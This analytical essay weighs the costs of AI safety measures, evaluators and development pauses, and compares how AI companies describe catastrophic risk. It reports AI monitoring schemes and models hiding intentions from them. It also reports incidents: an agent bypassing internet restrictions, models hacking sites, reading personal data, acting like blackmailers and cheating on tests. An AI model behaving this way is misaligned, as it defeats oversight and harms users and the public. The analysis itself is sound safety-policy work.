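If a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending of about $40 billion a year serves customers, inference costs $10 billion and the classifiers cost at most $500 million. At $10 million a life, an attack that killed a million Americans would be a loss of $10 trillion, so the classifiers break even if they lower the chance of such an attack by 1 in 20,000 a year. If they would stop half of the attacks that people might otherwise carry out with Claude's help, they are worth their cost when the chance of an attack without them is above 1 in 10,000 a year. Amodei thinks the risk of a major attack, added up over a few years and millions of users, is serious, which implies a chance far higher than that.

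But an attacker whom Claude refuses can try another company's model. If nine in ten would switch, the classifiers prevent a tenth as many attacks, and the chance of an attack would have to be above 1 in 1,000 a year to justify their cost. Amodei also worries that companies will drop their classifiers one after another to save money. Some cheap precautions avoid both problems because they work whichever model the attacker used. For example, he supports a law that would make suppliers of made-to-order DNA screen their orders, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

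*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring of its own models uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

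An OpenAI spokesperson said the company will not pass the 20 percent compute cost of its new safety monitoring on to customers, but the company did not say how much of its compute it monitors (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). If it monitors only a small part, the cost might be a smaller share of its total compute bill than Anthropic's 5 percent. Monitoring also depends on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and OpenAI's earlier research found that pressure on that reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions.

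### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Government supervisors already work inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same as Anthropic.

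Neither company has put a price on this. Fifty evaluators at $1 million each, including equipment, would cost $50 million a year, a small sum for companies of this size. The risk of leaking trade secrets is probably a bigger drawback than the expense. Evaluators don't make a model safer by themselves, but they let people outside the company check whether it is keeping a promise to slow down, and the promise means little without that check.

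Anthropic has already had one such review, in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's help with the research explained much of the change. The public learned this because METR published it, and that was well worth a few researchers' time.

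### The delays of 2026

OpenAI paused first, after the Hugging Face attack in July. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), contrasted the pause with the position of Anthropic, which had just said that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held.

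OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and published some results a few days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its new model, Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older model tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for these large improvements, so nobody can say how much the pause contributed.

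On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet, which OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed could not happen. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company abandoned that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the decision to growing reports of AI agents going rogue. By 28 September, OpenAI had also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company said it would release other models soon.

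Anthropic followed on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

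The delay is meant to give Anthropic time for specific work. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Having specific work planned makes the delay easier to defend than a pause without a plan. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued similarly about OpenAI's August pause that a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard instead of waiting for a fixed period.

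Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though they had fallen the week before. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

In January Amodei wanted governments to begin with limited rules, such as California's law requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices. He reasoned that companies could choose to bear the cost of precautions, but a law also imposes it on people who doubt the danger and may be right. He added that rules for a fast-changing technology often backfire, and that a badly written one might make companies run "safety theater" tests that waste time and protect nobody.

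By September he thought the whole industry should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up, an approach he calls pacing. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

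This is a real change, but Amodei had left room for it in his January essay by asking for stronger evidence first, and he now believes he has some. He still opposes a halt. In November he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and he thinks people can build it safely.

He did not support a pause in 2023, when an open letter asked labs to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, and could not deceive people or break into computers to any serious degree, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous system would fail. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year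 or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The argument is sound up to a point, but MIRI would say it also applies to superintelligence. If the worst problems appear only in systems that can already overpower people, researchers might learn as little about superintelligence from today's models as they learned about today's models from those of 2023. Amodei's view depends on the problems arriving gradually. The July and September incidents partly support him, since both were serious enough to learn from and small enough to survive.

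His plan would put evaluators inside every leading company, have companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and seek a global agreement. The Indian Express describes checkpoints that a model would pass only with evidence of alignment to match its abilities. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November he added a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use their latest models to train new ones, and asked that the US government have the power to temporarily stop a dangerous model's development.

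*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes beginning with a compulsory temporary pause in improving the most advanced models. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all their compute to serve customers, who would then get more use of existing models during the pause.

Slowing research might cost less than it seems to, according to Gan's model. In his scenario, a lab gives half of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and would take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts. Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Halving the compute for capability research slows progress only to about 71 percent of its former speed, because progress depends on the square root of compute. If a lab spends more than about 64 percent of its compute on capability research,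 customers lose less when the extra safety compute comes from that research than when it comes from their share, even after counting the later arrival of better models. A lab that puts 73 percent of its spending into things other than serving paying customers would be over that line.

Slowing down also adds some risk. Each new step in capability brings some danger however long it takes, but so does every month that a capable model is in use, and a slower pace means more of those months. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to make up for the extra months. Gan finds that compute spent on safety does more good early in those 18 months, since what researchers learn early protects everything that follows.

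### What people give up by waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows from experience how much harm delay can do. Two papers try to weigh that harm against the danger of an AI catastrophe.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines a society where AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The society can switch AI off whenever it likes, after which consumption stays where it is and the danger ends. Each additional year adds 10 percent to people's consumption and puts 1 percent of their remaining lives at stake. They should stop when these are worth the same, which happens when

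value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

Jones takes this ratio to be about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because life becomes more worth keeping and another dollar matters less. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the ratio is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It therefore reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about a third.

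Many economists think extra money loses its value faster than that. Under a common version of their assumption, the ratio reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 percent. The society should then stop after four and a half years, having run a total risk of about 4 percent. The technology and its danger are the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference in acceptable risk comes entirely from the assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value.

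Longer lives would raise the risk people accept from AI more than greater wealth would, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. Jones found that if AI also halved the death rate, even people who would otherwise accept only a few percent risk of catastrophe would accept around 25%.

Bostrom pushed this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, since everyone alive today will die of something. The average person has perhaps 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy young adult, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Taking the gamble would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of surviving were above 40 ÷ 1,400,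 or about 3 percent, so by that measure a 97 percent chance of extinction would be acceptable.

Few people would take that bet, with good reason. It resembles the devil's tickets in Beckstead and Thomas's story, where each new ticket has a better average outcome than the last, but a long series of swaps leaves the owner almost sure to die that night. The bet also assumes that superintelligence would end ageing soon after arriving, and it leaves out future generations, who would lose very little from a ten-year delay but everything if superintelligence killed their ancestors.

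The 97 percent figure comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, which is rarely the choice at hand. Bostrom's conclusion is less extreme when he compares building it now with building it later. He finds that waiting makes sense while safety is improving quickly, and that under many assumptions the best course is to move fast until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before using it fully. Amodei has a similar reason for wanting extra time now and not in 2023. Both think an extra month is more useful when researchers have a dangerous system, or nearly one, to work with.

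### The price of a year

Suppose AI will eventually raise US GDP by a fifth, or $6.2 trillion a year, and save 100,000 American lives a year, worth another $1 trillion. Delaying all of this by one year would cost the country $7.2 trillion. All American lives are worth about $3,400 trillion on the scale used earlier, so the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.21 percentage points.

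Delay costs more if AI's benefits are much larger. If AI would double GDP and prevent all of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year, a year's delay would cost about $61 trillion and would have to lower the risk by 1.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is impossible for somebody who puts the risk at 1 percent, but somebody who puts it at 10 percent could justify the delay if it removed about a fifth of the risk.

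The table compares this with the cheaper measures. It estimates the cost of the six-week delay as one company's entire compute bill for that period, at Anthropic's rate of spending. That overstates the loss, since the company still serves customers and its staff do other work. Any customers it loses to a rival are also not a loss to the country.

| Measure | Rough cost | Fall in extinction risk that would repay it |
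|---|---|---|
| Fifty outside evaluators for a year | $50 million | 1 in 68 million |
| One company's weapons classifiers for a year | $500 million | 1 in 6.8 million |
| One company's safety research for a year | $1.8 billion | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Six weeks' delay at one company | $4.6 billion | 1 in 740,000 |
| A year's delay for everyone, moderate benefits | $7.2 trillion | 1 in 470 |
| A year's delay for everyone, very large benefits | $61 trillion | 1 in 56 |
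| A halt of thirty years, moderate benefits | $216 trillion | 1 in 16 |

Costs rise gradually up to the six-week delay, then jump more than a thousandfold. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is only 1 in 10,000 can support the six-week delay and every cheaper measure, if each removes at least a fiftieth of the risk. Even if the thirty-year halt removed all of the risk, that risk would have to be above 6 percent to justify it. Pacing falls between the six-week delay and the thirty-year halt, and should cost less than a full year's delay because it slows progress without stopping it.

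Amodei does not quantify how much an extra year or two would help. If a year halved the risk, it would be worth its cost when the risk was at least 0.4 percent with moderate benefits, or 3.6 percent with very large ones. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold would be 4 percent even with moderate benefits. The argument about pacing therefore depends at least as much on what researchers could do with the time as on how likely catastrophe is.

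### How safety measures can fail

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method Christiano helped invent, also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety budget before anyone knows how well the research will work costs little, unless the research also advances capabilities. Gan notes that outsiders can see how many chips a lab has far more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. A rule that gave safety a third of all research spending could therefore mostly lead companies to relabel capability research as safety research.

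Spending can also go to measures that look impressive and do little, as Amodei's phrase about theatre suggests. The cheap measures in the table have a large margin for this. If a measure wastes nine-tenths of its money, each dollar of useful work has to lower the risk ten times as much to justify the total cost. For evaluators, that is still only 1 in 6.8 million. A year's delay for the whole industry has no such margin. If the time is wasted, the country has paid trillions of dollars for nothing. The delay could even do harm, because chip makers would keep producing chips during the pause. Companies could then train much larger models as soon as it ended, with less time to study the steps in between. Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

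Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for instance by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument best supports using models that are already reasonably well understood, which defenders could do during a slowdown, and is a poor reason to rush to train a system that nobody yet knows how to control.

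The hardest part of slowing AI development is getting rivals to slow down too. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Altman delayed OpenAI's share listing until 2027, citing safety, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But Donald Trump, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not accept the call to slow down, Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new products in the first days of October, and International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found no sign of a pause in them. Critics called the companies' agreement a cartel, and some forms of coordination would need the government to waive antitrust law.

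A company can delay briefly without losing its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, and a one-year delay would use up all of it. If a careless rival then reached superintelligence first, the delay might have raised the risk it was meant to lower. The one-year figures in the table therefore hold only if nearly everyone slows down.

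*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives one reason to think that governments could manage such restraint. Advanced AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which governments could try to control. The paper is still fairly pessimistic, especially about agreements between countries. Amodei would accept a deal with China only if each side could verify it with near certainty, or if it were limited enough for a country to survive the other's cheating.

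## How AI companies state the risk

The value of a slower pace depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and the companies building AI see more of the evidence than anyone else. But their statements are hard to use in calculating that value. The calculation requires a specific harm, a time period, a probability and the precautions assumed, and none of the main company statements since 2023 includes all four.

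### From three scenarios to 25 percent

In March 2023, Anthropic's essay "Core Views on AI Safety" described three scenarios for how dangerous advanced AI might turn out to be. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly enough to keep powerful systems safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but hard scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic did not assign probabilities to these scenarios, but said it would act as though the pessimistic one might be true until it had good evidence otherwise.

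Two months later Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no odds or dates.

Google DeepMind has described the risk without giving a probability. In 2025 its researchers published a paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. They thought such AI might arrive by 2030 and considered harms large enough to hurt humanity as a whole, but left society to decide which harms count as severe. Hassabis has called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. He declines to give a number because it would imply more precision than anyone has, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's on p(doom).

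Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The remark as quoted gives no time frame, and it could cover anything from extinction to a permanent dictatorship. Policymakers would need to know which outcomes he meant. On the cost figures used earlier, a thirty-year halt would be worthwhile if it removed a little over a quarter of a 25 percent chance of extinction. If most of the 25 percent is instead the chance of mass unemployment and repression, the same halt would probably cost far too much.

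In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "our odds are good", provided people act decisively and carefully. This sounds more optimistic than his 2025 remark but is compatible with it, since a 25 percent chance of disaster leaves odds of three to one in humanity's favour. Readers cannot derive a probability from the January essay. Amodei warned that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", because AI might advance more slowly than he expects or the dangers might not materialise.

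### What Anthropic means by "low"

The most detailed company statement is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, groups the report's contents into three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

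Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment alone from "very low" in February to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Anthropic also disclosed that it had a stronger internal model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release.

Anthropic had been describing the risk in gradually stronger terms before August 2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In another assessment before that August, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. A reader who follows only the adjectives would see a single increase, in August,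 and miss the smaller ones the company had already reported.

Anthropic bases its August rating on eight claims. Two of them support much of its argument about misalignment that its tests have missed. The first is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. The second is that, if it had gone unnoticed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

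Anthropic bases its judgment that such misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models received, and its direct tests of their alignment. It says each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts at 50 percent and each line, taken alone, would triple the odds against misalignment, lowering her estimate to 25 percent. Four independent lines would multiply the odds against by 81 and lower it to about 1.2 percent. But if all four would fail together, for instance because a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the last three add almost nothing and she should stay near 25 percent. The report's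 stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

Suppose also that "somewhat likely" means 60 percent. The chance that hidden misalignment exists and safeguards miss it is then about 0.5 percent if the evidence is independent and 10 percent if it isn't. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic. They also leave out whether the model could do catastrophic damage without anyone noticing in time. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities of that kind. If the evidence about the models' aims is weaker than it looks, the "low" rating depends mostly on what they can't yet do.

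### September 2026

The dispute that made these estimates famous began on 6 September, three weeks after the *Risk Report*. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, MyJoyOnline reported. His post got modest attention compared with what followed.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. The post received over 110 million views within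 days.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, but that present models pose a low risk. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

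News coverage changed or left out several details. Some reports said that Hubinger had resigned, but he stayed, and the second researcher to leave Anthropic was Joe Benton. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out the time frame of a decade, as did the summary beneath it. The headline also combined "10% chance" with "could kill", which made the claim weaker than Hubinger's. He had used "could" for what is possible and the percentage for how likely it is to happen.

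On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing. He feared that AI agents could take over the internet within a year, a narrower fear than Hubinger's, and asked every leading company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes Altman's endorsement of the proposal: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 14 September Altman named two ways things could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become concentrated in one person or company. Hassabis also endorsed Amodei's essay. Within a week, the heads of three competing laboratories had publicly agreed that their field was moving too fast, though none adopted Hubinger's number.

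### Low now, over 10 percent within a decade

Anthropic's "low" in August and Hubinger's 10 percent in September concern different things, though many people saw a contradiction between them. Anthropic rated the risk from its existing models under its existing safeguards, while Hubinger estimated what AI might do over ten years, including systems nobody has built.

A risk that starts small and grows quickly satisfies both. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year. It adds up to about 0.3 percent over the first five years and about 10 percent over the decade, with about 5 percent in the tenth year alone. A regulator might tolerate this risk in the first year, when it would only just meet the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for the public. Smoking is similar. A 35-year-old smoker has almost no chance of getting lung cancer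 this year, but more than a one in ten chance of getting it eventually if she doesn't stop.

The doubling is an assumption, and someone who expects AI progress to stall could accept the "low" rating and reject the 10 percent. But the August rating is not evidence against Hubinger's estimate, because low risk now doesn't rule out high risk later.

The confusion is understandable because both statements came from Anthropic, both were about "risk", and news reports often left out the limits that made them compatible (the cut-off of 15 July in one case and the decade in the other). People who already suspected companies of saying one thing officially and another among themselves could easily explain the difference that way. The ratings also don't indicate how the risk is expected to change. Writing "low for the models we had in July, and we expect it to rise" would leave less room for misunderstanding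 than writing "low".

### METR's reviews

METR checked the August rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

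The review cast less doubt on the conclusion than on the argument for it. This also helps resolve the supposed contradiction. If models are safe because they are weak, the rating will stop being valid as they get stronger, and METR estimates that their progress has sped up.

The October review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and its comments led them to change only minor wording and a point of method. Examples that Anthropic left out of the published version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

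A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, went further into the evidence. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended share-listing filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this view on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

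METR had far more material this time. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, and that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the size of the speed-up. METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings. They also acknowledged that the speed-up might apply only to tasks a computer can grade, not to messier work.

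*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies*, a 2026 column in The Blaze, questioned METR's neutrality. It pointed out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague and housemate of Amodei's, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority. It is fair to disclose these connections, but they would be more worrying if METR had simply endorsed Anthropic's work. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it receives access and computing credit from the companies it studies.

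### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to its business in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) quotes the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity".

Anthropic also listed much more immediate dangers, which Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху* ("Anthropic stirs up fear") summarised for Russian readers. Four of its models had got onto the internet and broken into outside websites. One model gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a user's personal information. Models had sometimes shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Further down, the list included the shortage of chips and the difficulty of predicting how much computing power the company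 will need.

The law gives companies a strong reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, but hardly ever over one that it mentioned and that never happened. So the word "could" in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks something is. Anthropic's prospectus does show that its lawyers considered extinction plausible enough to list, a risk that lawyers in few other industries have had to consider.

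### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's statements about the risk have become stricter but not more numerical. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reported the company's November 2025 position that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic and that nobody should *deploy* one without being able to align and control it. In September 2026, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should *train* an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Because training comes before deployment, this rule would apply much earlier.

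Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the end of November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

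OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies could compare their scores if they used the same text. But perplexity doesn't measure a model's goals or how it would use its abilities, so a regulator could use it to decide when to start worrying but not to judge whether the worry was justified.

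OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This is a strong promise, but nobody can be certain that a new system will stay under control, and the company does not say whether it would go ahead with a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of losing control.

The main statements compare as follows.

| Statement | Harm | Period | Number or word | Condition | Action asked for |
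|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Catastrophe from advanced AI | None | Three scenarios, no odds | How hard alignment proves | Research, and caution until the evidence is in |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe harm to humanity | None, though AI might match people by 2030 | None | None | Research on misuse and misalignment |
| Amodei to Axios, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | None | None |
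| Amodei, January 2026 | Several dangers of powerful AI | Next few years | "Our odds are good" | If people act decisively and carefully | Limited rules first |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models | Models up to 15 July 2026 | "Low" | Present safeguards | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% | None | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents take over the internet | 6 to 12 months | "Could" | If abilities outgrow safeguards | Pacing |
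| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | "Existential threat to humanity" | None | "Could" | None | None |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | People lose control of the future | None | None | If superintelligence comes without limits | Capability limits and shared standards |

Only Hubinger's statement includes a defined harm, a deadline and a number, and he was speaking for himself on social media. None of the companies has published a pair of projections, with and without further precautions, as the CDC did for Ebola. A government could use such a pair to see how much the companies think precautions would help. Amodei comes closest by making his optimism conditional on careful action, but he does not say how bad the odds would be without it.

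### The charge of fear marketing

Axios reported that people widely read Hubinger's post, published weeks before a share sale that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible mistake or calculated marketing. Those who see it as marketing reason that a product dangerous enough to end the world must be very powerful, and so worth buying. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that sceptics have long seen the companies' warnings as marketing. The Blaze's columnist called the fears "manufactured".

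Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", and the denial is believable. He was leaving, he accused his employer of irresponsibility, and he urged colleagues to call for different conditions. More than 1,300 employees across the leading laboratories had already signed a July letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. People with no AI product to sell give similar estimates, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent. It would also be odd to promote a company that is about to offer shares by saying it has no plan for controlling its future product.

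The *Risk Report* is better evidence on this point than any denial. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in it that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were switched off. This embarrassing oversight makes the company look careless, whereas a marketer would want it to look formidable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to. He gave the company credit, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. METR's remark about the examples missing from the public version is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

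Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a different suspicion, that the leaders of AI companies want to slow down because they have spent enormous sums on a race nobody can win. Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power don't fit this well. They fit better with a third complaint, that the company's warnings mean little because it keeps racing while it issues them.

Amodei answered that complaint in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed choices that had cost the company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the delay lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are strict enough that biologists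 joke about them and competitors use the strictness to sell their own models. He considers the computing deals ordinary business, and says a company has to be at the frontier for others to copy its safety practices.

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but notes that a cynic could find another motive for each. The companies' sincerity is probably not the best thing to argue about, since a warning can be honest and also good for sales. Whether the warning is true depends on the evidence about AI, and a reader who distrusts the companies can use outsiders' estimates.

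### The charge of seeking favourable rules

A large company can also gain from warnings if they lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own purposes. Critics of Anthropic have a more specific example in a bill that the company drafted and shared with Congress, which someone leaked in the autumn of 2026. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law, and that the federal rules replacing them would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the bill might be no better than passing nothing.

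Amodei replied that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, California's law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In June 2026 he publicly asked for the government to have the power to block the release of models, including Anthropic's. He agreed that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

The usual version of the charge is weak against SB 53, whose main duties fall on the largest developers, so a start-up would escape most of them. The leaked bill is harder to defend. Complying with one lenient federal law costs a company less than complying with several strict state laws, whether or not anyone intended that. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards invites a milder form of the same suspicion. OpenAI sensibly argues that cautious companies shouldn't lose out to reckless ones, but the companies with the most advanced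 models would have the most say in choosing the thresholds. The test for both companies is whether their proposed rules would ever stop them from doing something they want to do.

### The charge of softening

Coxon also thought executives describe the danger too mildly. Marks wrote of AI developers, "The more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, the people who approve the official wording are more worried than their junior colleagues.

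The clearest case is a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked into real systems. The company described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A badly set-up test let the models reach the internet, but they still chose to break in once they were there, and the letter drew attention away from that choice. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei said the company could have handled it better.

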